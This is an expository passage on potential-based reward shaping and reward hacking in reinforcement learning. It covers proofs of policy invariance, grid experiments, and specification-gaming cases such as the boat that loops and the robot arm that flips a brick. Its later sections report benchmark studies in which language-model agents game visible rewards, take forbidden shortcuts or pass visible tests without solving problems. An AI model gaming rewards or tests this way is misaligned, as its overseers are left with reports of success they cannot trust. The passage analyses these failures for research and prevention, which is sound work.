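The chain is one example of potentials that work. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that any choice of potentials works in any task that can be modeled as a Markov decision process. Let M be the original task, with reward R, and M′ the shaped task, with reward R′ = R + F. If F has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), M and M′ have the same optimal policies, a property called *policy invariance*.

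The theorem assumes a finite number of states. Without discounting, it also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state, where rewards stop. An agent that steps back and forth forever breaks this second assumption, although the potentials happen to work in the chain anyway. The proof below assumes γ < 1.

The proof starts from the *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of an action in terms of what follows it. Write Q*(s, a) for the action value in M under an optimal policy. This equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state:

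Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

where E stands for the average over the possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)] − Φ(s)

Now add γΦ(s′) inside the average and subtract it again. The subtracted copy can go inside the maximum, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

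The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F, so together with R they make R′. If we write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the line becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R′(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task M′. With a finite number of states and γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ must be the optimal action value in M′. In other words, shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The best action before shaping is still the best action afterwards, and no other action can overtake it. ∎

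We can check this on the chain. From B, stepping right and then going to the goal earns 98 without shaping, and stepping left first earns 96. Adding the potentials raises both returns by 6, the difference between the potentials of B and the goal. The returns become 104 and 102, so stepping right is still better by 2.

The same shift applies to the value of any policy, optimal or not. A policy whose expected return from some state is 5 points below the best in M′ is also 5 points below the best in M. Klassen concludes that potential-based shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. This is useful because learning algorithms rarely find an optimal policy. The theorem does not guarantee that shaping will speed up learning.

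### When a different bonus is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse for a designer who knows the possible states and actions but not where the actions lead or what rewards the task gives. For any shaping reward that is not potential-based, there is some task with those states and actions in which adding it produces a policy that is suboptimal under the original reward.

A bonus that depends on the action can change which action is best. Suppose an agent receives a bonus of 1 for pressing the left button and nothing for pressing the right one. In some possible task, both buttons lead to the same state and the original reward favours the right one by 0.5. The bonus makes the left button better by 0.5, so the agent learns the wrong choice. A difference in potential could not have caused this, because it adds the same amount to the reward for both buttons.

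The other danger is a loop that an agent can repeat to keep gaining reward. Parr explains the undiscounted case by requiring the shaping rewards around every closed loop to add up to zero. If some loop has a positive total, there may be a task where an agent can follow that loop with little loss of reward, and it will go round forever. If every loop adds up to zero, the shaping reward must come from a potential. The potential can be constructed by giving a starting state a potential of 0 and every other state a potential equal to the total shaping reward along some path to it from the starting state. Two paths to the same state must have the same total, since each forms a loop that adds up to zero when combined with the same path back.

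The result assumes that the designer does not know the task. In the chain, a bonus of 1 for each step to the right is not potential-based, but it is safe. Each step has a penalty of 1, so a round trip of one step right and one step left still loses reward, earning −2 + 1 = −1. If the penalty were only 0.1, the same round trip would gain 0.8. A designer who knows the penalty can therefore use a bonus that would be unsafe in another task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the reward changes that preserve a particular task's optimal policies.

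The theorem's guarantee does not cover the repaired bicycle reward either, although Randløv and Alstrøm's agent did reach the goal with it. The reward gave the agent a bonus at each step for facing roughly toward the goal, and did not subtract that bonus when the bicycle turned away.

### The best potential is the answer

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one, so a designer still has to choose a good one. The proof suggests an ideal choice, Φ(s) = V*(s), where V*(s) is the value of state s under an optimal policy in the original task. With this potential, and a potential of 0 at the goal, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is V*(s) − V*(s) = 0.

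In the chain, the optimal values of A, B, C and D are 97, 98, 99 and 100. With these as potentials, a step from B to C earns −1 + 99 − 98 = 0, and a step from B back to A earns −1 + 97 − 98 = −2. The step to the goal earns 100 + 0 − 100 = 0. Every correct step earns 0 and every wrong one earns −2, so the agent can identify the best action from the next reward alone and no longer needs to plan ahead. Laud and DeJong call this a reward horizon of one step.

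Parr makes the same point with value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate of each state's value from the next reward and the estimated values of the states that may follow. It usually starts by estimating every value as 0. With the ideal potential, those estimates are already correct, so the algorithm converges in one iteration.

A designer who knew V* would already know how to solve the task, so the practical advice is to use a rough estimate of V* as the potential. In Parr's example, an agent must keep a pole balanced on a moving cart and is penalized only for a crash. At first the agent has no reason to prefer a nearly upright pole to one that is about to fall. If the potential is minus the pole's angle from upright, the agent quickly receives evidence that tipping over is bad. A potential based on the bicycle's lean could have given Randløv's agent similar feedback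 before each fall.

### Grids and flags

Ng and colleagues tested this advice on a square grid, with the agent starting in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. At each step, the agent chooses north, south, east or west. It moves in that direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gives a reward of -1, with no discounting, so the value of a state is minus the expected number of steps to the goal.

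They estimated this from the *Manhattan distance*, the number of horizontal and vertical moves between the agent and the goal. An attempt to move closer makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, which gives

Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8

In a 10 × 10 grid, for example, the agent starts 18 moves from the goal, so the starting potential is −22.5. Each square of progress raises the potential by 1.25. Away from the walls, the agent therefore receives an average reward of −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0 for trying to move closer and −2 for trying to move away. These are the same rewards as in the chain with the ideal potential, although here the designer has used only the distance and a guess about how reliable each move is.

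Ng and colleagues compared learning without shaping, with Φ₀, and with half of Φ₀. The half-strength potential underestimates how far the agent has to go, but moves towards the goal still earn more on average (−0.5) than moves away from it (−1.5). Both potentials sped up learning, so a potential can be useful without accurately estimating the value.

Distance to the goal is less helpful when the agent has to do several things on the way. In a second experiment, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state recorded which flags it had already collected, because the same square calls for different moves before and after a flag. If t is an estimate of the number of steps needed for the whole task and n is the number of flags collected so far, the potential was

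Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

The formula assumes that the task has five legs of equal length and that the agent is halfway through the current one. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The agent can collect those 8 points only once per flag, since a flag stays picked up. If the agent could put one back, it would lose the 8 points.

Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate, and shaping again sped up learning. With the simpler estimate, the shaping reward is 0 until the agent picks up the next flag, so the agent still has to find each flag by exploring. But it receives a reward after completing one of the five legs, whereas the original task only penalizes each step until the agent has completed all five.

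## Crossing a grid with lava: what potential-based shaping leaves open

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but it doesn't cover how long an agent will take to find one or how often it will fail on the way. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured both on a small grid with lava.

The grid has 9 × 9 cells, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. A line of lava with one gap separates them, and the layout changes with every attempt. Stepping into the lava ends the attempt with a reward of 0. Reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps / 324), or about 0.94 for a 20-step trip. An attempt stops after 324 steps. The agent learns with PPO at γ = 0.99. It has no memory and sees only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells.

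Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two main potentials, each −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by its value at the start. The second uses the length of the shortest path around the lava instead. Both rely on the full map, which the agent cannot see. Including variations and a second task with a wall in place of the lava, they tested 16 conditions with ten runs each.

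### A bonus for standing still

The shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) can be split into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part is the agent's progress. The second remains even if the agent turns on the spot. At the start, where Φ is −1, it adds (0.99 − 1) × (−1) = 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over 324 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 1.1 from shaping and 0.94 from the task, so the idle agent has the higher undiscounted total.

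Discounting removes this advantage. The discounted shaping total after T steps, γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), is about 0.96 for the idle agent and 1 for the one that reaches the goal. But PPO learns from individual rewards and from their sums over short stretches, and the software in this experiment also rescaled the rewards. The idle agent's advantage in the undiscounted total could therefore still affect training.

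### Why the last potential has to be zero

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) can cause trouble because the agent's actions determine where an attempt ends. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, but their potentials are 1,000 and 10. From a state with a potential of 0, with γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 and about 110, so the agent chooses the one that earns 0.

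Grześ solves this by setting the potential to 0 wherever an attempt stops. The shaping total is then −Φ(s₀), which no action can change. In earlier work he had suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the total.

On the lava grid, this rule can make the immediate reward for stepping into the lava larger than the reward for stepping towards the goal. Suppose the agent is beside the lava, halfway to the goal in a straight line, so that Φ = −0.5. Stepping into the lava takes the potential to 0 and gives a reward of 0.99 × 0 + 0.5 = +0.5. The straight line from start to goal is √72, or about 8.5 cells, so the best step towards the goal raises the potential by about 0.118, to −0.382. That step gives a reward of 0.99 × (−0.382) + 0.5, or about +0.12, which is roughly a quarter of the reward for stepping into the lava.

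Dying is still never optimal, because an agent that walks on receives the rest of the shaping reward later. From this cell, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.5 whether the attempt ends in the lava or at the goal. The task reward is 0 for the lava and positive for the goal, so reaching the goal gives the higher return. But an agent that has never reached the goal has not experienced those later rewards, and the +0.5 for entering the lava arrives immediately.

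### Which distance to use

Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted from this calculation that shaping would increase deaths early in training, and it did. The table shows the results with lava. Success is the success rate averaged over all of training, from 0 to 1. Early deaths are the share of attempts that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps.

| Shaping | Success, 7 × 7 view | Success, 5 × 5 view | Early deaths, 7 × 7 view | Early deaths, 5 × 5 view |
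|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 23% | 19% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53% | 58% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 29% | 43% |
| One-sided bonus | 0.00 | Not tested | 8% | Not tested |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning with both views, although the evidence for the larger view is borderline (p = 0.0499, against 0.007 for the smaller one). The straight-line potential was no better than no shaping, and it more than doubled early deaths. View size had no detectable effect on how much shaping helped.

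The unshaped agents mainly struggled to find the gap in the lava. They seldom died after about the first 100,000 steps, but in one set of tests they had not crossed the lava line in 88 per cent of the episodes that timed out. The shortest path to the goal leads through the gap, while a straight line to the goal often runs into the lava.

Lowering the potential by 0.118 in cells beside the lava, as a warning, did not help. Since the potential in the lava itself has to be 0, a lower potential beside it increases the shaping reward for stepping in. The warning also covers the gap, which is in the same line as the lava.

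The one-sided bonus rewards any rise in the straight-line potential but does not penalise a fall, like the reward that led the bicycle to go in circles. An agent can step forward, turn round, step back and turn round again in six actions, gaining up to 0.118 each time. Repeated forever, this loop gives a discounted return of up to 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2, which is comparable to the discounted return for reaching the goal. All 20 runs with this bonus failed, ten with lava and ten with a wall, and the trained agents looped in almost every test.

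### A potential as a starting guess

An agent that learns action values starts with an estimate of them. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as leaving the reward unchanged and adding Φ(s) to the starting estimate of every action in state s.

The step from B to C in the previous section's chain shows why. The reward is −1, the potentials are 3 and 6, and there is no discounting. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, moves its estimate for an action towards a target, which is the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state. With shaping and starting estimates of 0, the target is −1 + (6 − 3) + 0 = 2, which is 2 above the current estimate. Without shaping, but with starting estimates of 3 and 6, the target is −1 + 6 = 5, also 2 above the current estimate. Both learners make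 the same correction, and they continue to do so if given the same experience. Their estimates differ by Φ(s) for every action in a state, so they choose the same way if they choose by comparing those estimates.

For a small task, Wiewiora therefore recommends simply setting the starting estimates. The equivalence also explains how a potential can slow learning. If the estimates start too low, the agent may settle for the first action that turns out better than expected, and the time it needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

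Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that even the ideal potential, V*, can fail for this reason. On a 25 × 25 grid, their agent learned quickly when its estimates started near 0, but did not learn within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. With this potential, no step gives a reward above 0, so when estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated and the agent keeps trying others. When they start at −1, even a wrong action can turn out better than estimated, so the agent repeats it.

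In general, the first trial of an action raises its estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the starting estimate. Starting estimates are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant c to the potential of every non-final state. This changes the reward for an ordinary step by γc − c = −(1 − γ)c, and the reward for a step into a final state by −c. The preferences between non-final states don't change.

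In Mountain Car, at γ = 0.99, shifting the potential by −100 adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step, which cancels the penalty of −1. DQN learned the best policies with this shift when the potential was based on the car's speed. The same shift also adds 100 to the reward for the last step, which suits Mountain Car, where ending the episode is good. In Cart Pole, where the agent must keep a pole balanced, negative shifts reduced performance to almost nothing, probably because dropping the pole now earned a large bonus.

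Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a shift for a different reason. In the task with a wall and a 5 × 5 view, every unshaped agent learned, but three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never did and moved in loops until time ran out. In those runs, timing out earned between 2.51 and 2.77 before discounting, compared with about 2.1 for reaching the goal, so the bonus for standing still seemed to be the cause.

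Adding 1 to the potential turned that bonus into a small penalty, but two of ten runs still never learned. Because the shortest path is 12 cells long, the change also gave the final step to the goal a shaping reward of −(1 − 1/12), or about −0.92, which nearly cancelled the task reward. The cause of the loops remains unknown, though possibly an agent that sees only a small part of the map cannot estimate values that depend on the rest of it.

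Khabibullaev and Dandekar used two small tasks with one set of PPO parameters, and they chose the shift experiment after seeing the loops. The comparison of the two distances is more reliable because they preregistered it.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve a potential while the agent is learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this also preserves the optimal policy, provided that the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time of the visit:

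F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached s and s′. The number added on arrival is then the number subtracted on departure, so the intermediate potentials still cancel. If a program recalculated the old state's potential with the updated function, they would not. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer applies, because starting estimates cannot anticipate later changes.

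To test the proof, Devlin and Kudenko gave each state a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In a maze whose best route takes 41 steps, the agent still learned that route, contrary to a common belief that the potential must stop changing first. It took longer than an agent without shaping, as one would expect when the potentials carry no information about the maze.

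When several agents learn together, such detours can affect the final result. In a game that Devlin and Kudenko also used, two agents can take a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate, earning 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they do not. They learned to coordinate less than 10 per cent of the time without shaping, and more often with random potentials. Under the theorem for several agents, potential-based shaping preserves the set of *Nash equilibria* (outcomes in which no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone), but it can change which one the agents reach.

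These results matter for recent systems that learn their potentials. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text, and relies on Devlin and Kudenko's proof to justify updating the potential during training. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) derives a potential from camera images for eight simulated robot tasks, and cautions that the guarantee does not apply because an image shows only part of the state. This caution may be stronger than necessary, because the potentials also cancel along any sequence of images, as long as the program subtracts the same number it added and sets the final potential to 0.

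Cancellation does not guarantee that training goes well. In *RECREG* (2026), Khabibullaev and Dandekar study agents that must obey safety rules. An automatically generated potential made learning less stable on a grid task. One algorithm settled on a suboptimal policy, and another on the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. They also cite Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), who used the agent's own value estimates as the potential, which helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews twelve families of methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and considers it an open question how the speed of reward changes relates to the stability of learning.

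### Novelty bonuses in potential form

In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) prevent novelty bonuses from changing the optimal policy by giving them as usual and subtracting their total on the last step. In two small grid tasks, this kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training.

The deduction has to make up for discounting, so it grows with the length of the attempt. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 requires a deduction of about 1.1 after 10 steps, 2.7 after 100 and 23,000 after 1,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards and long attempts. The agent never scored a point. Deducting each bonus one step later worked better, but not as well as the plain novelty bonus, which has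 no guarantee. Fading the bonus out by the middle of training worked at first, but performance fell as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

Forbes and colleagues then dropped the requirement that the bonuses cancel. Their method adjusts a bonus only if it would make a worse action look better than a good one, according to the agent's estimates of the task reward. Those estimates are poor early on, so the most successful version phases in the correction. It beat the plain bonus (p = 0.038), though its guarantee depends on the estimates becoming accurate.

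## A boat race, block stacking and driving: intermediate rewards that outweigh the goal

Designers often reward partial progress without making the bonuses cancel. The two best-known examples are a boat race from 2016 and a block-stacking task from 2017. Learning algorithms have improved a great deal since then, but the arithmetic that made the agents' behaviour rewarding still applies, and an audit of published rewards for self-driving cars found the same kind of fault.

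### The boat that never finished

In the video game CoastRunners, players try to finish a motorboat race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise the score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

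OpenAI did not publish the points per target, but Leike, Martic and colleagues rebuilt the problem on a small grid with exact rewards in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The boat moves round a ring of eight cells, and every second cell has an arrow pointing clockwise. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering an arrow cell clockwise adds 3. A lap therefore earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. The boat can also step onto one arrow and back off repeatedly, which earns 3 − 2 = 1 every two steps, or 4 in the eight steps a lap takes.

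The two behaviours produce the same sequence of rewards: +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. Their returns are therefore equal under any discount factor. In a 100-step attempt both earn 50, although one boat completes twelve and a half laps and the other none. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained on this reward alone finds the back-and-forth loop.

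Language models can learn the same loop. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grid into text and trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. All of them settled on the loop. The two largest earned about 22 points of visible reward but scored near 0 on a hidden measure of progress round the track. A much larger model, which had no training on the task, went round the track properly and scored 48 on the hidden measure, but it earned only 24 points of visible reward, about 2 more than the looping models.

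Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, because the models never tried a full lap during training. But trying one probably would not have helped much. Perfect lapping and perfect looping both earn a reward of 25 in the 50-step attempts they used for testing, so the reward would not have favored lapping even if an agent had discovered it.

Leike and colleagues note that the arrow rewards are not potential-based. A potential that depends only on the boat's position cannot reward laps, because the shaping rewards sum to zero around any closed loop, including the one the designer wants. One solution is to base the task reward on completed laps, giving +12 for crossing a start line clockwise and −12 for crossing it backwards. The potential can then be 3 for each arrow passed since the line. Without discounting, the boat still receives 3 at each new arrow but loses 3 if it backs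 off, so stepping back and forth earns a net reward of −2 per round trip.

### The arm that flipped the block

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward of 1 per step for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the arm learned nothing, because random movement almost never produces a grasp followed by a stack. They therefore added rewards of 0.125 per step for having the fingers around the brick and 0.25 for holding it at least 3 centimetres above the table.

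While Popov and colleagues were designing these rewards, one agent learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. They explain that they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. In the better-known account from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is high off the table when the brick is upside down.

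If the faulty reward also gave 0.25 per step, an arm that flipped the brick by step 10 would earn 140 × 0.25 = 35 over the rest of the attempt. An arm that tried to lift the brick and failed would earn almost nothing. Successful stacking was worth more than either, even under the faulty reward, since the agents that did it reliably earned over 100. But flipping was much easier to discover, and an agent that had found it had little incentive to learn grasping.

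Another agent picked up the brick but would not stack it, because it would lose the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with n steps left. Holding on earns 0.25n. If the arm tries to stack, succeeds with probability p and otherwise loses the brick for good, it earns about pn. Trying earns more only if p is above 0.25. An agent that starts out succeeding one time in ten does better by holding on, so it never gets the practice that would raise p.

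Popov and colleagues eventually solved the task by adding rewards that rose smoothly as the hand approached the brick and as the brick approached its destination. The second reward was worth up to 0.5 per step, which raised the chance of success needed to justify letting go to one in two. But it also led the agent to move the brick to where an attempt was likely to succeed.

### How many crashes a driving reward allows

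Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point per metre and loses 1,000 for a crash, which ends the trip. On a 1-kilometre journey, a safe arrival earns 1,000, a crash halfway earns 500 − 1,000 = −500, and staying parked earns 0. If p is the probability of arriving safely, driving and parking are equally good when

1,000p − 500(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 1/3. A car that crashes on two trips out of three does as well as one that never leaves the garage. At that rate it completes half a trip per crash and drives another half before crashing, so it covers 1 kilometre per crash. On a 5-kilometre journey, even a certain crash halfway beats parking, because it earns 2,500 − 1,000 = 1,500.

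Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this test to published research. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail, mostly with help from the original researchers. Nine of the ten had enough information to estimate the returns for crashing halfway through a trip, staying parked and completing the trip. In seven of those nine, crashing had a higher return than staying parked.

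The table compares the invented reward with three of the real ones. CARLA is a widely used driving simulator, and LeTS-Drive is a system for driving through crowds.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip | Distance per crash at which driving and parking are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, 1 km | −500 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 km |
| CARLA, 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None: a certain crash beats parking |
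| Crossing an intersection, 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive, 40 m | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but the reward's formula gives −2,342, which is also the figure that produces their result of 1.02 km.)

The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a collision that completely wrecks the car. That penalty cancels out a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The main deterrent to crashing is that the car forgoes the points for the rest of the journey.

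LeTS-Drive had the strictest reward of the nine. A car still earned more reward by driving than by parking, even if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. More careful assumptions are unlikely to remove a difference that large, though the calculations rest on assumed speeds and route lengths and ignore discounting. Also, one of the seven rewards that favoured crashing came from a racing game.

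Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, for example to keep the car in the middle of its lane or to discourage it from changing lanes. These behaviours usually help, but a car may need to change lanes to keep clear of a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined eight shaped rewards in detail. None came with a separate statement of the true reward or any guarantee that shaping was safe. All seven rewards that ranked the crash above parking were shaped, and the two that ranked it below were not. Those two still allowed far too many crashes, so removing the shaping would not be enough.

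Even a sensible measure of progress can fail to match what passengers want. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway through each trip with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. A reward proportional to progress gives both the same average score, but most passengers would prefer the second.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Perfect driving earns the most under the CARLA reward, as it would under a reward that took crashes seriously. The trouble lies in how the two rank imperfect drivers, and agents in training are imperfect. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore consider the ranking of all policies. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′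 for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

An agent that moved from π′ to π would score higher on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward. The two reward functions are *unhackable* if no such policies exist.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy reward includes only the attic. Cleaning just the attic therefore scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy includes both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, as long as the robot always or never cleans each room.

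That proviso matters because if the robot can also decide by tossing a coin, the two measures disagree, even though the proxy has not changed. Cleaning only the attic half the time, and nothing the rest of the time, scores 0.5 on both measures. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner, so the first policy scores higher on the proxy but lower for the owner.

By the main theorem, this almost always happens. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable pair of rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. The same condition applies if the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness. If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, some unhackable proxies do rank them differently from the true reward, but only by introducing or breaking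 ties.

The condition is strict because expected return is a sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. Suppose a car's owner values a journey at x − 2,000,000y, where x is the expected distance in metres and y the expected number of crashes, but the training reward is x − 1,000y. A change in driving style that adds 10 kilometres and one crash raises the training return by 9,000 and lowers the owner's by 1,990,000. Some change will raise one return and lower the other whenever the two trade metres against crashes at different rates. An agent that can randomise can usually make such a change in small steps, so even a slightly wrong proxy is hackable.

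Potential-based shaping satisfies the condition because the intermediate potentials cancel along any path. If the final potential is 0, only the starting one is left, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* states. The full ranking of policies therefore stays the same. This makes the shaped reward as safe to optimise as the original, but if the original is a poor proxy for the goal, shaping does not correct it.

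Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if an agent would never find the damaging policies. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition based on a reference policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy. In ordinary traffic, for instance, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes, but an agent that maximises average speed may make commutes longer.

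### Does hacking increase with capability?

In early experiments, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards while varying features such as model size and training length. More capable agents generally earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In four cases, the true reward fell suddenly once capability passed a threshold, so results from weaker agents gave little warning.

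Recent work on language models that write code often finds the opposite trend. In this work, a model hacks if it passes the tests without properly solving the problem. In *SpecBench* (2026), strong and weak models did almost equally well on the tests they could see, but the stronger ones did better on hidden tests. Even the strongest showed some gap between visible and hidden test results. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less hacking among more capable reasoning models from Anthropic, but more from OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 on ambiguous problems. It also warns that hacking may have moved to harder tasks rather than declined.

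These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in how their developers trained them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured hacking rates from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, which hacked only 0.6 per cent of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats this difference as suggestive evidence about one family of models and does not infer a general effect of scale.

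Studies that train models of several sizes on the same reward are more informative. In Çağatan and Zhao's boat race, the loop appeared at every model size. In another of their tasks, models learned to take a forbidden short cut when unsupervised, and the gap between visible and hidden reward narrowed at 14 billion parameters but did not close. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models, and less still with a better reward, but the hacking rate was 11.9 per cent even with the better reward and 32 billion parameters.

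A more capable agent is probably better both at working out what its designer meant and at finding loopholes, and which effect dominates depends on the reward. When a loophole earns as much reward as the intended behaviour, as in the boat race, greater capability gives the agent no reason to avoid the loophole.

### Scaling, capping and removing the bonus

A designer could reply that fixing these faults doesn't require a method as restrictive as potential-based shaping. They could shrink the bonus, cap it, or remove it before training ends.

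If the bonus falls from 1 point per metre to 0.001, with the crash penalty still at 1,000, driving beats parking only for a car that covers more than 1,000 kilometres per crash. That is a better standard for a trained car, but a beginner that crashes every 200 metres would lose a net 999.8 points per crash and learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection to heavy crash penalties and suggest starting with a policy that can already drive reasonably well.

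A cap works better against loops. Suppose the bonuses in any attempt add up to at least 0 and at most B. Let π* be the best policy for the task and π′ the best policy for the task with bonuses, with J and J′ as their expected returns without and with the bonuses. Then

J(π′) + B ≥ J′(π′) ≥ J′(π*) ≥ J(π*)

so chasing the bonuses can cost the best policy at most B in task return. If finishing a race is worth 100 and each of four targets pays 3 points once, B is 12. The boat might make a detour for a target, but it would not circle forever. For the robot arm, paying the grasping bonus once would remove the incentive to hold on to the brick. It would not correct the measurement error, so flipping the brick would still earn the bonus, though only once. The agent also needs to know which bonuses it has already collected, or identical situations will give different rewards for no visible reason.

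*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) prevents loops by making every intermediate reward negative, so that the agent cannot gain reward by staying away from the goal. But negative rewards can teach the agent to fail if failing ends the attempt. Çağatan and Zhao trained models on an island task with a penalty of 1 per step, and most learned to walk into the water, because drowning quickly brought a smaller total penalty than wandering.

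Gradually removing the bonus, known as annealing, has the strongest theoretical justification. Once the bonus reaches zero, the agent trains on the true reward, so the optimal policies are the original ones. *CompetEvo* (2024) does this with simulated fighters, which first receive dense rewards for basic skills and later only a reward for winning or a penalty for losing. Knox and colleagues propose a similar schedule for driving, in which the crash penalty starts small so that a beginner can practise, then rises to its proper value as the car improves.

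This restores the right objective, but the agent still has to learn from it. If a boat has learned only to step back and forth, removing the arrow rewards makes its loop worthless. The boat still won't learn what a lap earns unless it happens to complete one, and its habit makes that less likely than when it first faced the sparse reward. Çağatan and Zhao's models never tried a lap in training, and adding a standard bonus for more random behaviour did not get them out of the loop. The faded novelty bonus in the previous section failed in a similar way. Annealing is more promising when the agent already sometimes succeeds at the real task before the bonus is gone.

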